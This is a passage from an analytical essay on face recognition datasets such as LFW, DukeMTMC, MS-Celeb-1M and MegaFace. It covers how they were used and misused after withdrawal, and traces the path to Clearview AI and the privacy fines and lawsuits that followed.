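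Companies then put their scores in their publicity. In December 2015, Sighthound announced that it ranked first with 99.79%, ahead of Baidu's 99.77% and Google's 99.63%, according to Biometric Update's *Sighthound boasts LFW benchmark results for its facial recognition software*. Yi+ (2018), a Beijing company, advertised 99.83% in a press release. GIT Security's *New Record in Facial Recognition Database Test Set* reported that a record set by Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, put its technology in a "world leading position".

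Sighthound's lead over Baidu was only 0.02 percentage points, or about one pair in 6,000. The test contained at least five pairs with the wrong label, so a perfect algorithm would have scored only about 99.9%. Scores this close could no longer show which of the leading systems was better, even at verification.

At least one company had evidence that LFW scores did not carry over to real use. Researchers at Megvii, the Chinese firm behind Face++, reported in a single paper that their system scored 99.50% on LFW but did worse in a real security check. People in the industry therefore knew about the problem years before the dataset's creators put a warning on their website.

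A press release can't show whether the scores persuaded any police force to buy a system. A buyer might have run its own trial or relied on NIST's tests. But a buyer without technical staff could easily have taken a score of 99.8% on a university's test to mean that a search would be right 99.8% of the time.

### The 2019 warning, and whose fault it was

In 2019 the creators added a warning to the Labeled Faces in the Wild website that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for any commercial purpose. They gave four reasons. Verification results are a poor guide to how well an algorithm performs in searches. The dataset has few children, few people over 80, relatively few women, and very few or no people from many ethnic groups. It is too small to support strong conclusions about any subgroup. It also contains few pictures with poor lighting, extreme angles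 or low resolution, all of which are common in surveillance footage.

The 2007 report had presented the dataset's variety as a strength, and it was a strength compared with laboratory photographs. Peng and colleagues suggest that the change of tone came partly from newer research showing that face recognition works less well for some groups than others.

LFW's creators have a good defence. They built it so that researchers could compare methods, and its 2007 rules cover how to run sound experiments, not how to approve products. Vendors chose to advertise with it. They knew their customers and could have tested their systems on realistic searches, which a university group had no means of doing for them. The warning also directed readers to NIST's vendor tests as a resource designed for assessing commercial algorithms. A company that presented a research score as proof that its product was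 ready for use deserves most of the blame.

The creators also published companies' results on the dataset's website. The site's change log shows that they added results from VisionLabs, Aurora and Face++ between January and March 2014. In May, Huang and Learned-Miller issued new rules for the results page, which specified the training data allowed in each category. Under these rules, the curators could decline to publish a result if they couldn't tell which category it belonged to. They were willing to police the page, but only to keep the scientific comparison fair. They did not require companies to say what their products were for, or to state that the score did not apply to searches.

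They also understood the limits well before 2019, as their own office-building example shows. It appeared in a long survey for specialists, partly funded by the same intelligence research agency that backed IJB-A. A company's customer was far more likely to look at the results page than to read the survey.

It is unclear how much LFW's maintainers could have prevented. If they had refused commercial entries, companies could still have downloaded the test and advertised their own scores, though the university's website would not have listed them. A licence might have forbidden such advertising, but Peng and colleagues found that LFW never had one and that the 2019 warning is not legally binding. They also identified four companies that were actively advertising their LFW performance.

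Peng and colleagues propose separating blame from responsibility, so that someone who is not at fault for a harm may still be expected to help reduce it. They accept that maintaining a dataset for years is a burden, and that academics already get little credit for building one. In this case the burden would have been small, because the creators were still updating the page when the first of these companies arrived in 2014. They could have added a few sentences next to the scores to tell buyers that a high score did not mean a system was ready to search for suspects.

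## DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild kept their photographs online and added a warning, but those of several other datasets withdrew theirs in the spring of 2019, after reports about who was using them. Among them were DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the two most cited withdrawn datasets on a list of 54 that Peng and colleagues compiled. DukeMTMC consists of surveillance video of students at Duke University in North Carolina. MS-Celeb-1M contains about ten million photographs that Microsoft gathered from the web.

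### Eight cameras at Duke

On one day in March 2014, eight cameras filmed people walking across the Duke campus between lectures. Each recorded 85 minutes of high-definition video, for a total of more than two million frames. Five people then spent a year marking each person's path and linking appearances of the same person on different cameras. In 2016 Ergys Ristani, his supervisor Carlo Tomasi and three colleagues released the result as DukeMTMC (multi-target, multi-camera), a shared test for software that follows many people across several cameras. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

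The number of people filmed is uncertain. The team's paper mentions 2,700, but according to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), the annotation file lists 1,812 and the team's research usually gives 2,000.

The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that Duke's institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects, had approved a study in a "defined indoor space" whose data would go only to researchers who asked for it. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the videos on a public website. The board investigated only after press reports in 2019, and the website came down on 25 April.

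Tomasi apologised in a letter to Duke's student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). He had put up posters at every entrance to the filmed area, as the board required, with contact details for anyone who wanted to be erased from the recordings. Nobody got in touch, but some passers-by may not have read the posters. He accepted full responsibility for both departures from the approved plan, and wrote that the board was not to blame because he had failed to consult it "at critical junctures".

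He also wrote that he had never worked on face recognition, and that his group studied the motion of objects in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". This may describe his own interests accurately, but it omits the dataset's links to surveillance. Harvey points to a 2017 follow-up paper in which the dataset's creators named surveillance and security as applications for the automated analysis of crowds. Other researchers later used the footage in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces at low resolution. SeeQuestor, which sold computer vision software to police forces, helped fund QMUL-SurvFace.

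### Tracing the users

After the withdrawal, a Duke vice president told the newspaper that the university had no way of knowing how people had used the data. Adam Harvey, an American researcher and privacy activist in Berlin, and the technologist Jules LaPlace had already found out a good deal about this. They ran a project called MegaPixels, later renamed Exposing.ai. Harvey worked with the Financial Times on its investigation *Who's using your face?* (Murgia, 2019), which reported that by April 2019 he had collected more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 papers that cited them.

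*Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) describes how Harvey and LaPlace traced who had used a dataset. A dataset usually comes with a paper, which researchers cite when they use the data. Harvey and LaPlace collected the citing papers and read them to check whether the researchers would have needed to download the images. They dropped papers that mentioned the dataset only in passing. For the rest, they mapped the organisations the researchers said they worked for.

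For DukeMTMC, they verified 143 citations from China, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. The New York Times had listed these companies among the suppliers of face recognition software that police used to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Researchers at two military institutions, the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University, also tested software on the Duke footage.

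Most of this work concerned person re-identification, recognising the same person on different cameras. Many laboratories used a derivative called DukeMTMC-reID, made by cropping individual pedestrians out of the video. As in face recognition, a network turns each picture into a template and compares the templates. Academic Torrents' *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2016) lists 16,522 training pictures of 702 people, 2,228 query pictures of 702 other people, and a gallery of 17,661 pictures. For each query picture, the network ranks the gallery by similarity. A good system puts pictures of the same person, taken by other cameras, near the top.

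Such a system can use clothing and build, so it can work when the face is turned away. It can also follow an unidentified person from camera to camera, and if the police identify that person once, they can attach the name to the whole route. In *DukeMTMC4ReID*, another derivative of the footage, Gou and colleagues (2017) openly called re-identification "a critical component of modern surveillance systems".

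The citations do not show that any camera in China ran software trained on footage of Duke students. A company's researchers may test an idea on a public dataset and then build the product with the company's own data. The national totals also partly reflect how many people in each country work on re-identification. Harvey also lists papers supported or carried out by the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft, and remarks that they had the same technical reasons for using the footage as the Chinese users did.

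In other ways the method undercounts. It leaves out researchers who used only a model someone else had trained on the images, because this doesn't prove they had the images. It also can't detect users who publish nothing, probably including most police forces and many companies. And it depends on a public citation index. According to Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021), two links between another dataset and the National University of Defense Technology disappeared from the index Semantic Scholar after he wrote about them. He called this censorship, though the disappearance alone doesn't show who caused it or why.

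Even with these gaps, anyone with a citation index and enough patience could have done the same, because the papers were public and listed their authors' affiliations. Duke, the Army Research Office or the dataset's creators could have checked at any time after 2016.

### A cafe and a footpath

Two other withdrawn datasets contained images of people who did not know they were being recorded. In 2014 Stanford researchers took 11,917 images from a webcam that the owners of the Brainwash cafe in San Francisco streamed online, and used them to train software that finds heads in a crowd. Most of the faces were too blurred to recognise. Terrance Boult, at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, wanted recognisable faces. Harvey's *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* (2021) describes a camera with an 800-millimetre lens that pointed out of an office window at a path about 150 metres away.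 It photographed more than 1,700 people, mostly students, in 2012 and 2013. US defence and intelligence agencies paid for the work. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology later used the cafe images, and researchers at Beihang University, which does research for China's military, used the Colorado images.

Boult defended his project in more detail than any of the other researchers. In KUNC's *Study On Colorado Springs Campus Took Secret Pictures* (2019), he argued that face recognition was too entrenched to stop, and that if researchers did not improve it, systems would misidentify more people and violate their rights. Taking pictures secretly does serve this aim, because people behave differently when they know about a camera. His argument is a serious one about false matches, which a more accurate system would reduce. But greater accuracy would not protect someone whom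 the system recognises correctly and the police had no good reason to follow.

### A million celebrities

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set the task of recognising one million celebrities and linking each face to the right entry in a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts about people and things that can distinguish between two people with the same name. They mentioned captioning images and analysing news video as applications, which seem very different from policing.

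*Recognizing One Million Celebrities* describes how Microsoft's researchers built the training set. They ranked a million celebrities by popularity, took the top 100,000, and used public search engines to find about 100 pictures of each, which gave ten million. Software then found, cropped and aligned the faces.

The search engines had already largely matched names to faces. But the labels were unreliable, because a search for a name also returns pictures of other people. Several groups later released cleaned versions of the dataset.

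Many of the "celebrities" were not famous. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) filtered the names by their descriptions on Wikipedia and found 798 journalists, with 69,219 pictures between them. The artist Ai Weiwei appeared in 220 pictures and the filmmaker Laura Poitras, known for her work on surveillance, in 104. Microsoft had supplied only names for roughly 900,000 other people, including Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a book about surveillance by companies, and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers' privacy in the US.

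The names on Microsoft's list were useful even without pictures. Researchers at a laboratory that SenseTime shared with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list as search terms and collected about seven million more images of 285,000 people. Microsoft had not taken those images from the web, but it had supplied the names used to find them.

Harvey found that researchers at Canon, Hitachi, Huawei, IBM, Megvii and SenseTime, among others, had used the dataset in papers. Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory had also used it in a paper with colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology. That paper was about working out a scene's lighting from the faces in it, which has no obvious military use, though Harvey thought it might help with recognising faces in three dimensions.

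Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website in spring 2019, telling the Financial Times that it did so "because the research challenge is over". CentrumXP's *Baza twarzy Microsoftu usunięta*, a Polish news report, adds that the company denied the removal had anything to do with privacy. A spokesperson said that the site had served academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left.

Peng and colleagues doubted the official reason, since researchers rarely delete a dataset just because a competition has ended, and the removal came within days of a second critical report. The statement also left nobody at Microsoft responsible for the dataset. Earlier that year the company's president, Brad Smith, had called on governments to regulate face recognition because of the risk of misuse. That November, Microsoft researchers published a paper in which they used MS-Celeb-1M to train software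 for analysing facial expressions, and they released a smaller version of the dataset with the paper.

### After the withdrawals

Peng and colleagues measured what the withdrawals achieved. They listed the known derivatives of DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild, then, for each dataset, collected the papers that cited it or one of its derivatives and drew a sample. One of the researchers read the 946 sampled papers and noted which version of the data, if any, each had used. The table shows the results for the two withdrawn datasets as of 2021.

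| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers read | 275 | 276 |
| Papers read that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in 2020 papers, within the sample | 73 | 54 |
| Original files | No copy found | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 2 | 5 |
| Code repositories still offering pre-trained models | 0 | 20 |

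The samples cover about a fifth of the papers, so the true totals for 2020 were probably around 370 uses of DukeMTMC and 275 of MS-Celeb-1M. Some of those researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawals, as papers can take a year to appear. But the study missed derivatives that nobody had listed, so Peng and colleagues treat all their counts as minimums. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reports a separate count of at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC between its withdrawal and October 2020.

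Derived datasets explain most of this continued use. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets, 21 of which made a new application possible. DukeMTMC-reID is the clearest example. A program could generate it from the original annotations with little effort, and researchers used it far more than the original videos, which Duke removed when it closed its website.

Seven derivatives added labels such as sex, race or "attractiveness", and ten cleaned, cropped or realigned the images. Some were made for good reasons. Racial Faces in the Wild, for example, rearranged pictures from MS-Celeb-1M to help researchers reduce racial bias, although it used Megvii software to sort people into racial groups.

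MS-Celeb-1M was available again within weeks of its withdrawal. In June 2019 a company called Hyper.ai was sharing the files on Academic Torrents, and by 10 June people had downloaded them 44 times. That October, Imperial College London and a group called InsightFace ran a competition using a cleaned version of the dataset, and Huawei and the Chinese company DeepGlint provided prize money.

Neither withdrawal came with a clear statement, which might have persuaded some researchers to stop using the data. The Duke dataset's web address led to an error message, and Microsoft's page held only filler text. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, where a doctoral student in another country was unlikely to see it. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators announce a retraction wherever copies remain, and that conferences make authors check whether their data has been retracted. They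 acknowledge that both measures would work only on people willing to comply.

Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues cite, argue against deleting everything. They say people need to be able to study a dataset if it has shaped systems in everyday use.

The study's evidence of use ends in 2020, so it can't show how common these derivatives are today. Boult suspended the dataset of Colorado photographs in April 2019, but in 2024 researchers used a new version with more than 85,000 faces for a competition, the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*. Competitors had to find 1,000 known people and ignore everyone else, and the organisers penalised false matches. This is a much more realistic test than the ones in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The organisers stated openly that the test was for surveillance, and noted that people in such situations often do not know a camera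 is recording them.

### Licences that nobody passed on

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and forbade users to redistribute the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories containing models trained on the dataset. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, while the other 18 carried licences that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore download a working face recognition model without seeing Microsoft's terms. After the withdrawal, those terms were also hard to find, because the licence had disappeared along with the website.

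It is unclear whether these repositories broke the licence, because it did not specify whether its limits applied to a trained model, which contains no photographs. Peng and colleagues also read online discussions about commercial use of models trained on non-commercial data. One person wrote that more or less everyone assumes the restrictions do not carry over, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers acknowledge that this is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the 18 repositories.

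Microsoft didn't clearly separate research from business either. In 2017 it ran a competition based on MS-Celeb-1M that companies could enter. The winner, OrionStar of Beijing, announced its result in a press release. A company can do research without selling the result, so this was not necessarily a breach. But a company that learns how to build a better system can hardly avoid using that knowledge in its products.

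DukeMTMC's licence also prohibited commercial use, and Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had violated this restriction. But it did not cover armies and police forces, the users critics feared most, because they are not commercial users.

Boult set a different condition for the Colorado photographs. He told Murgia that company researchers could use them to improve their products if they published their work. At least four private companies had downloaded the dataset, and none seemed to have published anything. Somebody checked every request for this dataset, but the condition still seems to have had little effect, because it applied to what the companies did after they received the files.

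### What the ethics boards looked at

Duke's board had sensibly required that people ask for the videos. This would have given the university a list of users and let someone refuse a request from a military laboratory. The team instead offered the data on a website and published a paper about cameras on the campus, so the breach was public. The board apparently relied on researchers to report their own changes, and it did not check for nearly three years.

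Stanford's rules were less strict. University spokesperson E.J. Miranda told The Stanford Daily (*As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions*, 2020) that informed consent was not required for existing public images of this kind. The cafe's owners, who had presumably never thought about computer vision research, had installed the webcam and streamed the pictures. The university therefore held that its researchers had not collected the data, and it did not consider itself responsible for what had been recorded. Miranda also said that Stanford does not track the use of research materials once they are public.

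This is a fairly clear case of diffusion of responsibility. The cafe could leave questions about the research to Stanford, which could in turn leave consent to the cafe. Most customers did not know there was anything to ask about.

Colorado's board did review the secret photography, according to Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced*, and the project went ahead. Boult argued that people have no right to privacy on a public path, and that he had collected no names. He also stressed that the government had paid for the research but never received the data. But the agencies were paying for better methods of recognising people at a distance, and they could get those methods without receiving the photographs.

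The conditions and exemptions that the three universities described all concern the people in the pictures: where researchers may film them, whether they must agree, and who may see the result. A review board could apply all of these correctly and still approve a project that helps others track strangers. Peng and colleagues conclude that review boards are poorly suited to research on datasets and that nobody should rely on them to govern it. They propose dividing the work among creators, users and conferences, but there is a risk that each will again leave it to the others.

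### Leaving people out, or inventing them

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) tested whether it matters to people's safety if their own photographs are in the training set. It used ArcFace, a leading open-source system that others had trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with about 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people.

The researchers chose 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, with equal numbers of men and women, and took 50 pictures of each person from another dataset. They hid one picture of a person among more than a million pictures of other people, and searched for it with each of the other 49 pictures of that person. They repeated this until every picture had been hidden once, for a total of 2.45 million searches per group.

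The system ranked the hidden picture first in 79.71% of searches for people it had trained on and 75.73% of searches for people it hadn't. The difference was much larger for women (80.93% against 74.17%) than for men (78.50% against 77.30%).

So inclusion in the training set made people somewhat easier to find. The experiment tested one model, and only on people well known enough to be in these datasets. Some of the test pictures may also have been in the training set, since both collections came from the web, which would exaggerate the difference. The hidden picture was always present, so the test did not measure false matches.

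I find the lower figure more important than the gap. The system had never trained on the second group, yet it still picked the right picture out of more than a million about three times in four. A training set mainly gives a system the ability to recognise people outside it, so someone who got their photographs removed from every dataset would gain very little protection. Consent still matters for other reasons, such as people's right to decide what others do with their pictures.

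Dulhanty and Wong knew that Microsoft had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, but they used a derivative of it because they wanted their results to apply to real systems. They explained this choice in their paper. Their audit is an example of research that complete deletion would have prevented.

Synthetic faces, computer-generated pictures of people who do not exist, are one possible replacement for photographs taken without consent. They could spare people from appearing in a training set, but the program that generates them often has to learn from real photographs first. Harvey notes that Nvidia researchers made a dataset of Flickr pictures that was used in face-generation experiments. He used the technique to show what the Colorado pictures looked like without exposing any student, and he trained his generator on more than 90,000 face regions from that dataset. A developer could avoid using photographs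 taken without consent by paying volunteers to be photographed or by drawing the faces with 3D graphics.

Testing is needed to show whether a system trained on such faces recognises real people equally well. The better it recognises them, the more useful it is to police searching for someone who never gave consent.

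## From MegaFace and free code to Clearview AI

The University of Washington built MegaFace, which tests whether a system can find a face among up to a million others, from pictures people had posted on Flickr. Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004, encouraged its users to choose Creative Commons licences, standard permissions that let strangers reuse a photograph on certain conditions. The photographer grants the licence, and the people in the picture have no say in it. By 2010 Flickr held more than 100 million photographs with such licences, according to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021).

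In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a research collection of 99.2 million of these photographs and 800,000 videos. Its creators included researchers from Berkeley, a US national laboratory and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. Nobody told the Flickr users, but the creators did add one safeguard. They shared links instead of image files, so a picture would drop out of the collection if its owner deleted it or made it private.

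IGPA's copy of the 2019 New York Times investigation *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* describes how this failed. A security flaw let outsiders open some photographs that users had since made private. Some researchers, including the University of Washington professors Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and Steve Seitz and their students, also downloaded the photographs and handed out their own copies.

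The first version of MegaFace, in 2015, had a million photographs of about 690,000 people. The researchers did not know anyone's name, but they could tell people apart using Flickr account numbers and group photos, since two faces in one photo almost always belong to two people. The collection grew to 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, about seven each, which made it useful for training as well as testing. Because parents post so many pictures of their children, it included many children, a group that face recognition handled badly.

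Harvey found that 69% of the photographs had licences that barred commercial use. All of them required credit to the photographer, which he says MegaFace did not give. The university's spokesman said each photo carried a number that led back to the photographer's Flickr account because the researchers had wanted to honour the licences. Reporters used those numbers to find the families. One person they traced was a 15-year-old in Las Vegas whose uncle had posted toddler pictures of him after a family reunion.

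### Who asked for the faces

People who downloaded MegaFace had to agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. When the New York Times asked for access, the university granted it within a minute. By 2016, more than 300 research groups had worked with the data, according to the university.

The reporter Kashmir Hill obtained the university's records of who had asked for MegaFace. The thousands of names included Europol, the Danish and Turkish police, the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman, In-Q-Tel, and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI, was also on the list, though his request doesn't show what he did with the pictures.

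Several of the parties gave the New York Times an explanation in 2019.

| Party | Explanation |
|---|---|
| David Ayman Shamma, who helped create Yahoo's collection | The team wanted to "empower the research community", since a few large companies had far more data than everyone else |
| SmugMug, which bought Flickr in 2018 | Yahoo had created the collection years earlier |
| University of Washington | All uses of the photographs were lawful, and the lead researchers had moved on to other projects |
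| SenseTime | Its researchers used MegaFace only for academic purposes |
| NtechLab, a Russian company | It deleted the data after the university's competition, and never trained its main algorithm on it |
| Amazon | Its use complied with Illinois privacy law (it declined to explain how) |
| Philips | It was never aware of any Illinois residents in the data |

The companies' answers may all be true, but as with MS-Celeb-1M, a company can still use what it learns from research to improve its products. Other people had used NtechLab's technology to expose pornography actors and identify strangers on the Russian metro. None of the published explanations mentions anyone studying such uses before the data was released.

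The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020. Like Microsoft with MS-Celeb-1M, it said that the competition was over.

### Free code with a polite request

Building a face search also requires software. Google published its FaceNet method in 2015, and within about a year a group at Carnegie Mellon University released free code based on the paper. *OpenFace* (Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan) made it possible to run such a network on an ordinary computer. Its code repository (Amos, Ludwiczuk and colleagues, 2016) also included programs for comparing two pictures and for recognising particular people, as well as scripts for training new models.

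OpenFace's developers asked people to use it responsibly and wrote that they did not support applications that violate privacy or security. But this was not a condition of use, because they released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, including commercial ones. Nobody had to apply for the code, so the developers had no list of users like the one the University of Washington had for MegaFace.

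In an interview with the EFF, a digital rights group, Hill discussed one explanation for such releases: the pleasure of solving a technical puzzle, or "technical sweetness", can blind developers to what others will do with the solution. This doesn't quite fit OpenFace, whose makers saw the danger and warned against it. Under the licence they chose, they could not enforce the warning.

### What Clearview added

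Ton-That founded Clearview with Richard Schwartz. A US federal appeals court ruling, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), describes the product as a search engine for faces. Clearview's software copies photographs from public websites, makes a template of every face and records the address of each page. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back the photographs with the most similar faces, along with links to the pages they came from. Those pages often give the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

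Free code could already make and compare the templates. In *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, Hill concluded that Clearview had made no technological breakthrough. She called its achievement "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it did what more capable companies had been unwilling to do. In a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, she said that developers had shared the algorithms online and that websites protected their photographs poorly. She did not say in the interview which code Clearview started from. The only evidence linking Clearview to public datasets is Ton-That's request for MegaFace.

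Clearview itself mainly contributed the photographs. It claimed to have more than three billion in January 2020 and 30 billion by 2023, taken from millions of sites including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Venmo. One search for Hill found her in profile, walking past in the background of a stranger's picture, and she recognised herself by her coat.

The company was also willing to sell to almost anyone. It pitched the app to grocery stores, hotels and property companies, and gave it to potential investors to try. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, had a waiter photograph his daughter's date in a restaurant to find out who the man was.

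Politics may have played a part from the beginning. HuffPost reported that Charles Johnson, a far-right activist who worked with Ton-That, told a source in 2016 that the technology might "identify every illegal alien in the country". That report relies on an unnamed person's memory. A pitch to the Hungarian government is better evidence, because in it the founders said they had tuned the tool to identify people connected with the financier George Soros and his foundation. Ton-That now describes himself as apolitical. The view that surveillance was the aim from the start is much more convincing for this company than for the researchers whose methods it used.

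Clearview's backers said little. One conceded that the technology might lead to a dystopian future, in Hill's first article on the company, which a blog copied as *Uploaded Thousands of Photos How Long for Facial Recognition* (2022). Biometric Update's *Would you buy a used face-scraped dataset from Hoan Ton-That?* reported that Ton-That declined to name his major investors in a television interview, to "protect their privacy". In the same interview, he argued that the people in his database had no right to privacy because they had posted the pictures themselves. That argument does not cover people whose relatives posted the pictures, like the boy in Las Vegas.

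Police officers told Hill that the app worked like nothing they had used before. The Atlanta police had a memo by Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, saying that officers could legally use Clearview. The memo was part of the company's effort to win over police, so it was hardly an independent check.

Clearview could see how the police used its app. When officers searched for the face of Hill, a reporter, at her request, the company phoned and told them to stop talking to her, and for a time it blocked all results for her. Clearview used this control to protect itself, but it could also have used it to look for officers who misused the app.

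### The companies that held back

Google built a face search tool before Clearview did. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said it was the one technology the company had built and decided to withhold, because of what a dictator, for example, might do with it. Facebook's engineers made a baseball cap with a smartphone on the brim that called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at, but the company did not release it. Both companies also bought start-ups working on similar products.

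This is a poor example of diffusion of responsibility, since both firms considered the harm and held back because of it. Hill thinks their restraint kept the technology from the public for years. But no one else had to follow their example, and a start-up with few employees and little reputation to lose could enter the market they had left empty.

The restraint also did not extend to publishing research. Google withheld a product but published FaceNet, and Facebook published DeepFace. Other researchers could then reproduce the methods, as OpenFace did. Publishing had benefits, including for people who unlock their phones with face recognition, and someone else might have found similar methods anyway. Still, the two companies examined the risk of a finished service much more carefully than the risk of publishing how to build one.

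Facebook also had the photographs, and Hill suggests it might have done more to prevent scraping. After her article appeared in 2020, several platforms sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop scraping and delete their pictures. As of 2023 none had sued, and as far as Hill knew, Clearview had deleted nothing. By then another site, PimEyes, offered the public a face search with a smaller database that left out social media.

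### The evidence that it solves crimes

Clearview's best-documented success began in May 2019. Hill (2021) recounts that Yahoo had found photographs in a Syrian user's account that seemed to show a man sexually abusing a young girl. His face was grainy and at an angle, and investigators did not know who or where he was. A Clearview search found him behind a counter of workout supplements in the background of someone else's Instagram photo, taken at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas. A Department of Homeland Security agent phoned the supplements company, and officers eventually found and arrested the man.

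A search of mugshots would have missed him if he had no criminal record, so the size of the database mattered. The phone call also mattered because it gave the police evidence besides the match. In another case, Louisiana police obtained a warrant after a Clearview match for Randal Reid, who had never been to the state, and he spent about a week in jail.

There are other reports of success. Many police departments used Clearview to identify people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Ukraine has used it to identify Russian spies and dead soldiers. The federal court in Chicago that handled the privacy suits noted that the database had helped solve crimes and exonerate wrongly accused people. But the company's own claims need checking. BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview advertised its role in solving one case to police forces across the country, and that the New York Police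 Department said the app had played no role.

Individual successes can't show how often a search points to the wrong person. Clearview advertised 99% accuracy, but that figure, like accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, is a poor guide to how a system performs when searching a huge gallery. Even if the system wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion, a search of 30 billion photographs for someone who wasn't there would produce about 30 false matches. To judge the product, one would need to know how many searches the police ran, how many gave a correct lead, and how many led them to an innocent person.

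### Fines in Europe

European regulators fined Clearview for collecting people's faces without a legal basis. Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023) lists fines in France, Italy and Greece. Clearview refused to pay the French fine of about $20 million, but Hill says privacy law did force it to stop doing business in Europe. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces for such databases. In 2021 the Swedish regulator instead fined a customer, the police, more than $300,000 for using Clearview illegally. The police are based in Sweden, so they can't ignore the fine as Clearview did in France.

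In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the higher tribunal found that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police did not exempt it.

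Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). According to Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case, Clearview also argues that even if its customers monitor people, its services to foreign states fall outside UK law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

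The case depends partly on whether a vendor can leave responsibility with its customers, which here are foreign governments that British regulators can't normally pursue. If Clearview won on every point, it could keep collecting images of British people's faces, and the ICO could hold nobody to account.

### The Illinois law

Illinois had passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, when few people in the technology industry were paying attention. A company called Pay by Touch had gone bankrupt with many Americans' fingerprints on file, and legislators worried that it would sell them. The act requires private companies to get consent before they collect a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional.

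The New York Times estimated that between 6,000 and 13,000 people in MegaFace lived in Illinois. A single company that scanned all their faces could therefore owe between $6 million and $65 million. But the act does not cover public bodies, as the University of Washington pointed out, so the companies that used MegaFace could be liable under it, while the university that gave it to them could not.

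The threat of lawsuits changed what companies sold. Google did not offer Illinois residents a 2018 feature that matched selfies with works of art, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over face recognition in users' photographs. Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. A permanent court order now bars the company from giving private parties access to its database unless they comply with the Illinois act, and Clearview had to let Illinois residents opt out. Since then it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. It has also extended the opt-out to residents of some other states with new privacy laws, including California and Virginia.

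Compensation has been harder to obtain. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so lawyers for the people in its database negotiated a share of the company instead. If Clearview sold itself or listed on the stock market, those people would receive the value of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million in January 2024. Alternatively, they could receive 17% of its revenue over a set period. At the Illinois minimum of $1,000 each, $51.75 million would compensate 51,750 people, in a state of more than 12 million.

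All eight original class representatives refused to agree to this deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would gain if Clearview grew. The mediator answered that a trial might bankrupt the company and leave them with nothing.

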